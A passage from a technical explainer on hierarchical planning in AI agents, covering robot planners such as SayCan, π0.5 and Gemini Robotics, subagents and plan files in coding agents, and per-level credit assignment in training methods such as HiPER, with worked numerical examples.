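"Pick up the sponge" sounds the most useful but ranks last, and the robot goes to look for a sponge instead. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80. Even if the language model's scores stayed the same, the product for "pick up the sponge" would then be 0.48, the highest of all the skills, and the robot would choose it.

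SayCan's skills nearly meet the full definition of an option. The learned policies can choose a "terminate" action, which serves as the termination condition. The value function acts as a graded initiation set, giving a probability instead of the classical yes or no. But it estimates only whether the skill itself will succeed, while a value function over options would also include the value of the rest of the task. SayCan can therefore pick a step that is easy now but makes a later one impossible.

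Another weakness of the feasibility scores was that they could describe a different policy from the one moving the arm. The most successful policies learned by imitating 68,000 demonstrations that operators recorded over 11 months, while the value functions came from reinforcement learning in a simulator.

The trials are now mostly of historical interest. They used PaLM, a language model Google had introduced that year. The researchers gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Human raters judged separately whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction and whether the robot fulfilled it.

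| Trials | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, all 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, all 101 instructions | 81% | 60% |
| Mock kitchen, 15 long instructions | 73% | 47% |
| Later test with drawers, 21 requests | 100% | 33% |

Moving to the real kitchen lowered planning success by 3 percentage points and execution success by 14, so the unfamiliar surroundings mainly hurt the skills. The gap between planning and execution was widest in the drawer test, where the plan was always correct but the robot usually couldn't carry it out. On the long instructions, most failures occurred because the language model ended the task too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

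Removing the value functions cut the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen from 84 to 67 per cent. The share fell most, from 64 to 18 per cent, on 11 instructions written to depend on the state of the robot and the room. It did not change on 15 instructions that spelled out what to do. We would expect this pattern if the value functions supplied knowledge of the scene.

Ahn and colleagues also tested a single-level version that gave the whole instruction to the skill policy. It completed none of the tasks, but the policy had learned only short commands, so the result doesn't show that a single-level policy trained on long instructions would fail.

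### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan's language model gets no feedback on whether a skill worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the plan still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text to the prompt after each skill, reporting whether it had succeeded and which objects were in the scene. The language model could use this feedback without further training.

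The kitchen experiment consisted of 120 evaluations. In some of them, people deliberately interfered to make a skill fail. SayCan alone completed 30.8 per cent of the tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7 per cent, and adding the list of objects as well raised it to 60.4 per cent. The gain was largest when people interfered. On tasks that combined driving with handling objects, the added feedback raised SayCan's success rate from 0 to 75 per cent with interference, and from 50 to 75 per cent without it.

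A person supplied the object lists in the kitchen, which inflates the result. In a smaller test at a table, with two tasks and ten runs of each, software supplied both kinds of feedback, and success still rose from 20 to 90 per cent. The success detector can also be wrong. If it misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step, and if it reports a success that didn't happen, the planner continues as if the step were done. Sometimes the planner ignored correct feedback and chose skills involving objects that weren't there.

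A simulated version of the table test included a single-level policy trained directly on four of the instructions. It did badly on its own, partly because it didn't stop when the task was done. When the researchers stopped it on completion, its success at putting all the blocks in a given bowl rose from 32 to 94 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best two-level version. With this help, it beat the two-level version on three of the four familiar instructions, though two of those wins were narrow. On four unfamiliar instructions, it scored zero on all four, while the two-level version averaged 50 per cent. In this test, then, the language planner helped by recombining skills for new requests and detecting when a task was finished, but it was no better at carrying out familiar instructions.

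### One executor for free-form instructions

Each skill added to SayCan needed its own description, policy and value function. Later systems replace the list of skills with a single executor that accepts instructions in ordinary language. The executor is usually a vision-language-action model, which is pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output robot movements. It outputs these movements in chunks, each a short sequence of future motor commands.

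The robotics company Physical Intelligence built two influential systems. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) takes requests such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" and accepts corrections while it works. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) pairs a planning model, called the orchestrator, with a separate action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer orchestrator, released in July 2026.

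| System | What the upper level emits | When it runs | What the executor receives | What ends a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | A command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce" | Every second, and whenever the user speaks | Camera images, the robot's joint positions, the command | A different command |
| π0.5 | A subtask such as "pick up the plate" | Less often than the executor | Camera images, the robot's joint positions, the subtask | A different subtask |
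| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | An instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | When a step ends or the plan needs to change | Camera images and the instruction | The orchestrator's judgment that the step has succeeded |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | A call to an action model or another tool | Continuously, on live video, while the robot moves | Camera images and the instruction | The orchestrator's judgment from the video |

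The gap between the two time scales is much wider here than in the twelve-turn cup task. π0.5 issues 50 motor commands a second, so cleaning a kitchen for 10 to 15 minutes takes 30,000 to 45,000 of them.

In π0.5, the same model plays both roles. Black and colleagues write the joint probability of a subtask $\hat\ell$ and a chunk of actions $a$, given the observation $o$ and the overall task $\ell$, as

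$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

The first factor on the right doesn't contain $\ell$, so while the robot is picking up a plate, the executor is given "pick up the plate" but not "clean the kitchen". Any detail of the user's request that matters for the movement therefore has to be in the subtask. DeepMind's action model adds its own levels. It can split "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" into segments of a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket, and then into phrases such as "close the gripper".

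In Hi Robot and π0.5, a step lasts as long as the upper level keeps giving the same command, and neither system has a separate detector for the end of a step. Shi and colleagues considered one, but found that querying the upper level again every second worked well. *τ0-VLA* (2026) also generates the subtask afresh at every inference step, but it keeps a memory of the execution so far and can use extra computation before committing to a subtask. Black and colleagues report that π0.5's upper level is sometimes easily diverted from the task, and the robot may open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

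DeepMind's orchestrators explicitly judge whether a subgoal is complete, which is still hard to do. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just started to nearly finished. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing.

### Feasibility without a value function

Hi Robot and π0.5 have no skill list, so they can't use SayCan's estimate of whether each skill would work. They learn what is feasible from examples instead. Shi and colleagues cut recorded demonstrations into segments of one to three seconds, labelled each with a command, and used another model to generate user requests that might have led to that command. The upper level learns from these to issue commands that robots have carried out in similar scenes. Black and colleagues also had experts choose subtasks for the robot in real time,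 and from these choices the upper level learned which subtasks worked with that particular executor.

Hi Robot and π0.5 each tested a general OpenAI model as the upper level, with a list of common commands to choose from. In Hi Robot, GPT-4o lost track of the situation once the robot started moving, and at one point issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". Hi Robot's own upper level, a much smaller model, chose suitable commands over 40 per cent more often on average than GPT-4o. In π0.5, GPT-4 did worst of the planners tested.

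Those results are probably out of date for general models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition for simulated household robots, still relies mainly on a trained executor based on π0.5, but it uses an agent built on GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent could solve some tasks that the trained executor could not. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) notes that frontier models can now issue robot actions directly, though their reliability varies by task.

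A system that learns from examples which subgoals are feasible no longer provides a number to check before the robot moves. Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that the two levels of their system have no information about each other's abilities beyond what the training examples convey. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a DeepMind benchmark that measures, among other things, the orchestrator's ability to predict whether a task is possible and to ask a person for help when it is unsure.

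### Comparisons with a single level

Shi and colleagues compared Hi Robot with a flat policy trained on the same data, including the invented user requests. The two-level system scored higher on both how well its choices matched the user's wishes and how many objects ended up in the right place. When asked to clear away only the yellowish things, the flat policy often cleared everything. The evaluator didn't know which system was running, and each system had 20 trials per task. Hi Robot uses two models of about three billion parameters where the flat policy uses one, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. When an expert typed in the commands, the executor made almost no mistakes, so most of Hi Robot's remaining errors come from the upper level.

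Black and colleagues tested separately how π0.5 benefits from training on subtask labels and from writing subtasks at run time. The full model, which did both, performed best. A version that trained on subtask labels but received only the overall task at run time came second, and a version that never saw subtask labels did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to name the steps, and a robot could keep that part without writing subgoals while it works. The full model also outperformed an expert who chose the subtasks by hand, which was unexpected because the researchers had included the expert as an upper bound. The model may have learned better than a person which phrasings suit its own executor.

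The gap in DeepMind's comparison is bigger but harder to interpret. On eight long tasks, the action model alone reached at most 44 per cent progress, while the full system often came close to 80 per cent. Some of those tasks required a web search, and the orchestrator is a larger model with a better understanding of the world, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a second level. Changing only the orchestrator is more informative, and the table gives the share of subtasks that failed, by cause.

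| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Specialized orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

A second level helps much less if it plans badly. The action model also failed less often with the better orchestrator, although both systems used the same action model. Perhaps the better orchestrator gave it instructions that were easier to carry out.

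A cleaner test ran the action model alone, with and without the written steps it produces before moving. Writing the steps considerably improved its progress on multi-step tasks. DeepMind's explanation is that the model can use what it learned from text and images to break "sort the clothes" into short steps, and each step is then simpler to turn into movement.

### Where words are too coarse

The subtask "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should grasp the handle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the successor to π0.5 passes down more than text. A separate image generator takes the current camera views and the subtask, and draws what each camera should soon show. It was trained on the frames at the end of labelled segments, so its picture for "open the fridge door" shows roughly how the scene should look when the step is over, including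 where the gripper is. These images partly restore the exact target states that older two-level agents used, alongside the text.

Other labels in π0.7's training data describe how quickly and how well the robot did the task. Each episode is labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the points where the robot made a mistake. These labels let the executor learn from clumsy episodes without imitating them. At run time, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work with no mistakes. Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the executor also works when it gets only some of them.

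*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists other things an upper level can pass down, including a two-dimensional path and a mid-level motion command. Motion commands can still be in words. RT-H, a system cited in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), uses phrases such as "move arm forward", which people can easily correct. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains one executor to accept several kinds of command, so the upper level can vary how detailed its commands are.

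Timing is a problem for any slow planner, whether or not it gives subgoals in words. ER 2 can locate a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. π0.5 would send 48 motor commands in that time, and pouring for a second too long can overfill a cup. One answer is to let the fast level run faster and handle more by itself. *Physical AI* describes HiRT, in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast policy. Doubling the control frequency left success on static tasks about the same but raised it on dynamic tasks from 48 to 75 per cent. In Helix, a system from the company Figure AI, the levels don't communicate in words. According to *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, its slow model sends a continuous signal to a policy that runs 200 times a second.

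Force is even further removed from the upper level's instructions. "Pick up the cheese slice" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze, and in π0.5 the executor sets target positions for the arms and gripper, not forces. A simple controller then tracks those positions, so the pressure on the cheese depends on how far the executor tries to close the gripper.

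## How web and coding agents carry out plans

Web and coding agents do not have to turn words into force and movement, as robots do, because their primitive actions are already text. Their main difficulty is fitting everything the model uses into its context window, the most text it can take in at once. A long job can fill the window with file contents and error messages.

OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the guide to its coding agent as of June 2026, describes a bug that this section uses as a running example. On a settings page, a user switches on "Enable alerts" and clicks "Save". The page reports success, but after a refresh the switch is off again. The user wants a small fix and a test for the bug, and forbids any change to the format other programs use to exchange data with the server. Suppose the cause, which nobody knows yet, is that the page sends the setting as "alerts" while the server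 expects "alerts_enabled".

### One bug, four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agent stores no plan and runs the loop that Bolin describes. It reproduces the bug, searches the code, reads a few files, finds the mismatch, corrects it and runs the tests. Researchers often call this style ReAct, after a prompting method in which the model writes reasoning before each action. Any subgoals in that reasoning are stored only in the transcript.

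A second kind of agent writes the whole plan first and then follows it. The plan might be to reproduce the bug, correct the code that writes the setting to the database, add a test and run it. The second step is a wrong guess, because the database code works, and an agent that follows the plan anyway will edit that code needlessly. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in web agents, where an executor with a fixed plan may keep following it after a search has returned nothing.

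In the third arrangement, the planner revises the plan as results come in. Once the agent sees that the setting never reaches the database, the planner replaces the bad step with "find out what the page sends". The revised plan can also include what the agent has learned, but each revision requires another model call.

In the fourth, a coordinating agent hands subgoals to worker agents, usually called subagents, and receives their reports. The setup page of OpenAI's *Subagents* describes three workers for a very similar bug. One reproduces the failure in a browser, another traces the relevant code without editing anything, and the last makes the smallest possible fix once the cause is clear. For the alerts bug, the browser worker would report that the page sends "alerts", and the code worker would report that the server expects "alerts_enabled". The coordinator needs both reports to identify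 the bug, so it has to combine them before briefing the worker that makes the fix.

Plans can also branch. In *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally* (Kumar, Khatri and Karande, 2026), the agent builds a tree in which each subgoal returns success or failure to the one above it. A group of subgoals may run in sequence, stopping at the first failure, or as fallbacks, stopping at the first success. In a third type of group, every subgoal runs regardless of the others' results. For example, "find the fault in the server code" and "find the fault in the page" would make natural fallbacks.

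### Where the plan is kept

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and in most set-ups it can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan first. An optional setting lets the user clear the planning conversation on approval, so the agent starts work without the exploration that led to the plan. Codex also has a plan mode, in which it gathers information and asks the user questions.

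A task list stores the plan as separate items. Anthropic describes each item in Claude Code as pending, in progress or completed, with Claude updating the status as it works. According to Anthropic's guide to the task tools, an item can also record its owner and which other items block it. For example, "correct the name" can be blocked until "find the cause" is completed. Unlike a plain numbered plan, the list marks the current step, so a program can detect where one segment ends and the next begins.

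OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends keeping the plan in a file that the agent revises as it makes progress or discovers something. The file has to contain everything a newcomer would need, so that an agent could restart the work from the plan alone.

Where the plan is stored matters most when the conversation outgrows the context window. Claude Code and Codex both then use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files it has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file has more than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path, and the agent has to reopen the file to see its contents.

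If a plan exists only in the conversation, compaction removes any part that the summary leaves out. If the summary of the alerts job keeps "the names don't match" but omits the rule about the data format, the agent might change the server to accept "alerts", which would fix the bug but break the rule. Users can specify what the summary should keep, or put lasting rules in the project's main instruction file, which reloads automatically. A short plan file that the agent has just updated would probably be among the five files it re-reads.

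### What a worker receives and returns

By March 2026, coding agents widely supported subagents, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic says that a subagent in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context containing its own standing instructions, a task message from the main agent, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. "Find the cause of the alerts bug" would therefore be a poor task message, because the subagent also needs the steps that reproduce the bug. The built-in subagent for exploring code doesn't load the project's instruction files, so the main agent has to repeat any relevant rules in the task message.

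Only the worker's final message returns to the main agent, according to Anthropic's developer guide. If a worker reads 30 files of 2,000 tokens each and writes a 300-token report, the main conversation grows by the report and the task message instead of by the 60,000 tokens in the files. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, from July 2026, adds that the worker's transcript goes into a separate file and that compacting the main conversation doesn't affect it. The main agent can usually resume the worker later with its history intact.

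A fresh worker resembles an option more closely than a subgoal midway through a long transcript does. Its behavior depends mainly on its instructions and the current files, and it has a definite beginning and end. It also has a description of when the main agent should use it, which serves as a loose starting condition. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a worker that inherits the whole conversation. A fork needs less briefing, but its behavior again depends on everything that came before.

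The main agent then has to choose its next step based on a summary. If the code worker reports only that the server saves settings correctly, the report leaves out which name the server requires. The main agent can request more detail, but first it has to detect that something is missing.

Workers can also affect one another without exchanging messages. OpenAI's multi-agent tools for developers, demonstrated with GPT-6 Astra in the October 2026 documentation, give the coordinator and its workers separate contexts but one shared set of files. If one worker edits the settings page while another is still reproducing the bug, the bug may seem to disappear. Claude Code can instead give a worker its own copy of the code, though someone then has to merge the changes.

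### How a step counts as done

Claude Code labels a worker's output as partial when the worker reaches its turn limit. Codex has an experimental tool that starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, and each worker must report a result exactly once. If a worker exits without reporting, Codex records an error in that row.

These rules show only that a worker has finished and reported, not that it did the job properly. The statuses in a task list have the same limitation, because the model sets them itself. OpenAI therefore advises users to include a "Done when" line in their request, stating, for example, that the tests pass or the bug no longer occurs. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a command that keeps Codex working across successive exchanges until it reaches a stopping condition it can verify.

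A good test for the alerts bug saves the setting, reloads the page and checks the switch. The agent should run it before the fix as well as after, because a test that passes both times doesn't detect the bug. The test covers only that switch, so another one on the same page could still have the same fault. The step "find the cause" has no direct test. The agent has to judge when its explanation is good enough to act on, and can confirm it only when the fix works.

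### Training a separate planner

The products above mostly use one general model for both planning and execution. Erdogan and colleagues instead trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one as the planner and one as the executor. They tested the pair on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include an online shop, a forum and a map. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes all of it.

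The difficulty was finding plans to learn from. A language model that has never used a website tends to write plans that don't match how the site works. The researchers therefore worked backwards from successful runs:

1. GPT-4o wrote new user requests modelled on existing ones.
2. WebRL, an existing web agent with no separate planner, attempted them, and another model kept the runs it judged successful.
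3. GPT-4o read each successful run, wrote a plan that would have led to it, and assigned the run's actions to the steps of the plan.
4. The planner learned to write such plans from the request, and the executor learned to choose actions from the plan and the current page.

Each plan made in this way consists of steps that an agent has carried out. But a run gave about eight examples for the executor and only one for the planner. To give the planner more examples, GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more requests with plans in the same style, then another 5,000 resembling tasks the system had failed. No agent had carried out these added plans. For replanning, GPT-4o also received the original plan and the run so far, and wrote a revised plan.

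The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Each row from the third down adds to the one above it.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Best-trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained on the benchmark's own examples | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Plans from new successful runs | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| 10,000 generated plans | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6 | 43.6 |
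| Replanning after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Written reasoning before plans and actions | not tested | 57.6 |

An untrained planner helped the untrained executor but lowered the trained executor's score by 13 percentage points, so a plan that doesn't fit the website can be worse than no plan. The fully trained planner, with its plan kept fixed, beat no planner by 6.7 points, or 11 of 165 tasks, which could be partly chance. Replanning helped more, adding another 17 tasks.

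WebRL, the single-level agent that supplied the training runs, was trained by reinforcement learning and scored 49.1 per cent on the same benchmark. The two-level agent overtook it only after the researchers added replanning. The first row does not show what the two levels contribute by themselves, because the agent without a planner lacked both the 15,000 extra plans and the second model.

Replanning after every action also lets the planner use information the executor finds along the way. When a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a software project, the planner can't name that person until the executor has opened the list of contributors. Because the executor discards old page contents as it goes, the plan also serves as its memory. Some of the gain may therefore come from better memory and a second look at each page, rather than from committing to a subgoal for several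 turns. If the planner changes the current subgoal after every action, the agent no longer makes that commitment. Erdogan and colleagues note that replanning this often is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

Researchers still work backwards in this way. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol divides recorded runs into subgoal segments and marks poor actions. The system also checks for misunderstandings between planner and executor. If the two interpret the same screen differently, it lists the conflicts and has both re-examine the screen before the agent acts, without assuming that either is right.

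### Saving context is a separate motive

The shorter credit chains in the cup task help only while training is changing the model's weights. When a user asks Claude Code or Codex to fix the alerts bug, the weights don't change, so handing part of the job to a worker can't improve credit assignment.

The concept page of OpenAI's *Subagents* names two problems with a crowded context. In "context pollution", useful information is hard to find among logs and notes. In "context rot", the model performs worse as less relevant material builds up. Subagents, compaction and the option to clear the planning conversation address both problems because they can keep the main conversation short. A self-contained plan file makes it safe to lose the rest of the conversation.

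Subagents save space in the main agent's context, but OpenAI warns that they use more tokens in total than a comparable single agent because each makes its own model and tool calls. Claude Code can offset some of the extra cost by giving simple jobs to a cheaper model.

Delegating subtasks to parallel workers also saves time when the agent runs. Claude Code runs workers in the background by default, with up to 20 at once and three layers of delegation, while OpenAI's developer tools default to six at once. If the browser and code investigations take ten minutes each, running them at the same time saves ten minutes. The fix and its test still have to wait for both. OpenAI recommends parallel workers mainly for reading and checking, since workers that edit code at the same time can make conflicting changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise keeping short jobs, and steps that depend heavily on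 one another, in the main agent.

Task lists keep track of progress, and plan modes let the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts editing, but neither makes the agent much faster.

A developer could use the same structure for training, for example by giving the coordinator separate credit for each job it delegates. The product documentation covers only how the products are used, so it is not evidence of how the companies train their models. *Plan-and-Act* trained its planner to imitate written plans and did not estimate the advantage of choosing one subgoal over another, so it is not evidence for shorter credit chains.

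### Do strong models still need written plans?

The clearest recent gain from explicit subgoals comes from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Kumar and colleagues tested on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld. Acting turn by turn, the model completed 19 per cent of the tasks. Adding a tree of subgoals raised this to 24 per cent, and adding a tree search over single actions instead raised it to 28 per cent. Either of these gains could be due to chance, but with both additions the model completed 65 per cent.

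A likely reason is that each search is much shorter when it covers one subgoal. With five possible commands per turn, there are about 244 million possible sequences of twelve turns, but only 1,875 in total if the turns are split into three separate searches of four. These figures overstate the practical difference because the actual search ran only three rounds per action and was far from exhaustive. The method also needs a way to try actions before committing to them, which is possible in a game or a copy of a code folder but mostly not on a live shopping site.

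For the strongest models, the evidence comes mainly from their makers' recommendations. Claude Code now provides its task-list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list" and advises developers to turn the tools on only if their own software reads the list, for instance to display progress. The company can observe many coding sessions, so its decision carries some weight, but the documentation gives no measurements. Newer models may still plan, since a model can do so in its reasoning without calling a tool.

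In June 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 for most Codex tasks but still told users to ask for a plan first if a task was complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. It also advised breaking complex work into small steps, which are easier for Codex to test and for the user to review. This advice is compatible with Anthropic's decision. A model that can remember the remaining steps gains little from a list of them, but memory doesn't resolve an ambiguous request, and planning first gives the user a chance to clarify it.

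## Crediting a subgoal apart from its execution

An agent can fail the cup task in at least three ways. It may put the cup away without cleaning it, because it chose the wrong subgoals. It may choose the right subgoals but drop the cup at the sink and never pick it up. Or it may pick up the cup on turn 4 and keep the subgoal "find the cup" until it runs out of turns. The final reward is 0 in each case, so it can't be used to distinguish these failures.

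A training method that spreads this reward over everything the agent wrote will teach it some wrong lessons. After dropping the cup, for example, the agent will become less likely to write "clean the cup", even though the subgoal was sound. To avoid this, training needs separate advantages for choosing a subgoal, carrying it out and deciding when to replace it. The separation can't be complete, because a subgoal's value depends on how well the agent can carry it out, and "clean the cup" is a poor choice for an agent that can't work the tap.

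### Earlier two-level training

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) separates levels on a smaller scale. Its upper level treats a whole utterance, such as a question in a guessing game, as one action, while its lower level treats each token as an action. A critic learns the value of whole utterances, and the token-level policy receives each utterance's advantage as a reward when the utterance ends.

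The ArCHer paper compares its method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. Much of that gain may come from ArCHer's reuse of old data, which PPO discards after each update. Each utterance lasts only one turn, so ArCHer can credit a turn separately from its tokens, but not a subgoal separately from the turns that carry it out.

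*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates subgoals from turns in a system called GLIDER. GLIDER learns mainly offline, from recorded runs instead of new attempts. The planner's reward is the sum of the environment's rewards during the segment. The executor's reward is 1 if the system judges from the environment's text that the subgoal was completed, and 0 otherwise. For example, an executor told to go to the kitchen earns its reward when an observation confirms that it has arrived.

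Under this scheme, an executor that completes a pointless subgoal still gets a reward of 1, while the planner that wrote the subgoal gets nothing. But if the executor drops the cup, the planner also loses its reward, however sensible the subgoal was. Over many runs, the planner learns how well each subgoal works with this particular executor, which helps it choose subgoals, but any single run can be misleading.

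Hu and colleagues tested GLIDER on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it scored 68.3 out of 100 on unseen tasks, and a version without the upper level scored 53.9.

### Three decisions on every turn

Peng and colleagues' method, HiPER, derives separate learning signals for the planner and the executor from the outcome reward and some small penalties. It doesn't check whether a subgoal was completed.

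Let $q_t$ be 1 if the agent switches and 0 if it keeps the old subgoal. Each of the three fields that the model fills in on every turn has its own probability:

- $p_t^{\text{switch}} = \pi_\theta(q_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1})$ for the decision to keep or switch, given the state and the old subgoal;
- $p_t^{\text{high}} = \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)$ for a new subgoal, given the state;
- $p_t^{\text{low}} = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, o_t)$ for the action, given the state and the current subgoal.

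The probability of the whole output is the product of three factors:

$$p_t = p_t^{\text{switch}} \times \big(p_t^{\text{high}}\big)^{q_t} \times p_t^{\text{low}}$$

When the agent keeps its subgoal, the exponent is 0 and the middle factor becomes 1, because copying the old text involves no choice. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the policy gradient splits into three terms, each with its own advantage:

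$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(A_t^{\text{switch}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t^{\text{switch}} + q_t\,A_t^{\text{high}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t^{\text{high}} + A_t^{\text{low}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t^{\text{low}}\Big)\Big]$$

Each field's advantage applies only to the tokens in that field. A single update can therefore make the agent more likely to write the subgoal "clean the cup" and less likely to let go of the cup. But the same weights produce all three fields, so a change meant for one can still affect the others.

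The advantages need two kinds of baseline, which come from one critic network with two outputs, or heads:

- $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it chooses a new subgoal in state $s$.
- $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the return it can expect if it acts under subgoal $o$ in state $s$.

Sharing the network limits the extra memory needed. Peng and colleagues measured about 0.8 per cent more memory use per processor than with ordinary PPO, which also needs a critic.

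### Credit for subgoals

Let $b_k$ be the turn on which the agent starts its $k$-th subgoal, and let $n_k$ be the number of turns in that segment. In the cup task, the boundaries $b_k$ are turns 1, 5 and 9. HiPER treats each segment as one large step. As in the Q-learning rule for options, the step's reward $R_k$ is the discounted sum of the rewards within the segment, and the value of what follows is discounted by $\gamma^{n_k}$. GLIDER's update instead applies the discount once per subgoal, so the value of what follows is discounted by the same amount whether the segment lasts four turns or forty.

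The segment error compares the situation at the end of the segment with the situation at the start. With $v_k$ as shorthand for $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$, the value at the $k$-th boundary, it is

$$\delta_k^{\text{high}} = R_k + \gamma^{n_k}\, v_{k+1} - v_k$$

The subgoal's advantage adds later segment errors with shrinking weights, as generalized advantage estimation does for single turns:

$$\hat A_k^{\text{high}} = \delta_k^{\text{high}} + \lambda\gamma^{n_k}\,\delta_{k+1}^{\text{high}} + \lambda^2\gamma^{n_k+n_{k+1}}\,\delta_{k+2}^{\text{high}} + \dots$$

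Suppose the agent succeeds at the cup task, there is no discounting, and the critic's values at the three boundaries are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The critic's estimate of the chance of success rose while the agent looked for the cup and fell while it cleaned the cup. No further reward is available after the last segment, so that segment's error is the reward of 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6.

| Subgoal | Segment error | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
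|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cup | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Clean the cup | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Put the cup away | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The subgoal "clean the cup" gets negative credit at $\lambda = 0$, because it left the agent in a worse position, and positive credit at $\lambda = 1$, because the episode succeeded. The credit changes sign at $\lambda = 1/3$. Peng and colleagues use 0.95, so the subgoal would get almost as much credit as under the whole-episode rule.

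The same thing happens in reverse if the agent fails at the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, "find the cup" gets an advantage of −0.45, even though the search went better than expected. So with only a few segments per episode, most of a subgoal's credit still depends on the final outcome. A smaller $\lambda$ would make the credit more local, but if the critic's value of 0.4 was too low, penalizing "clean the cup" would be a mistake.

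### Credit for actions

For actions, HiPER computes an error on every turn:

$$\delta_t^{\text{low}} = r_t + \gamma N_t - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_t)$$

Here $N_t$ is the value of the next state. Within a segment, it is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1}, o_t)$, the value of continuing with the same subgoal. On the last turn of a segment, it is $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})$, the value of choosing a new subgoal at the next boundary. For example, when the agent picks up the cup on turn 4, the error uses the value of holding the cup and choosing what to do next, because the value of still looking for the cup would be much less informative.

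The action's advantage adds up errors from the current turn to the end of the segment, and no further:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{low}} = \sum_{\ell=t}^{b_{k+1}-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell-t}\, \delta_\ell^{\text{low}}$$

What happens at the sink therefore affects the credit for the search only by gradually changing the critic's estimate of the value of having found the cup.

Suppose that in the segment where the value fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent drops the cup into the basin on turn 7. It later picks the cup up and still succeeds. The values in this table are also invented.

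| Turn | Value before | Value after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 1$, turn 7 gets an advantage of $0.40 - 0.75 = -0.35$. A flat agent with the same value estimates and whole-episode returns would compute $1 - 0.75 = +0.25$, so it would learn to drop the cup more often.

The table also shows what the segment error of −0.2 consists of. Before the agent chose a subgoal, its situation was worth 0.6. Once it had chosen "clean the cup", the value rose to 0.7, so the choice itself was worth +0.1. The four turns of execution then cost 0.3. Without discounting, this holds for any segment:

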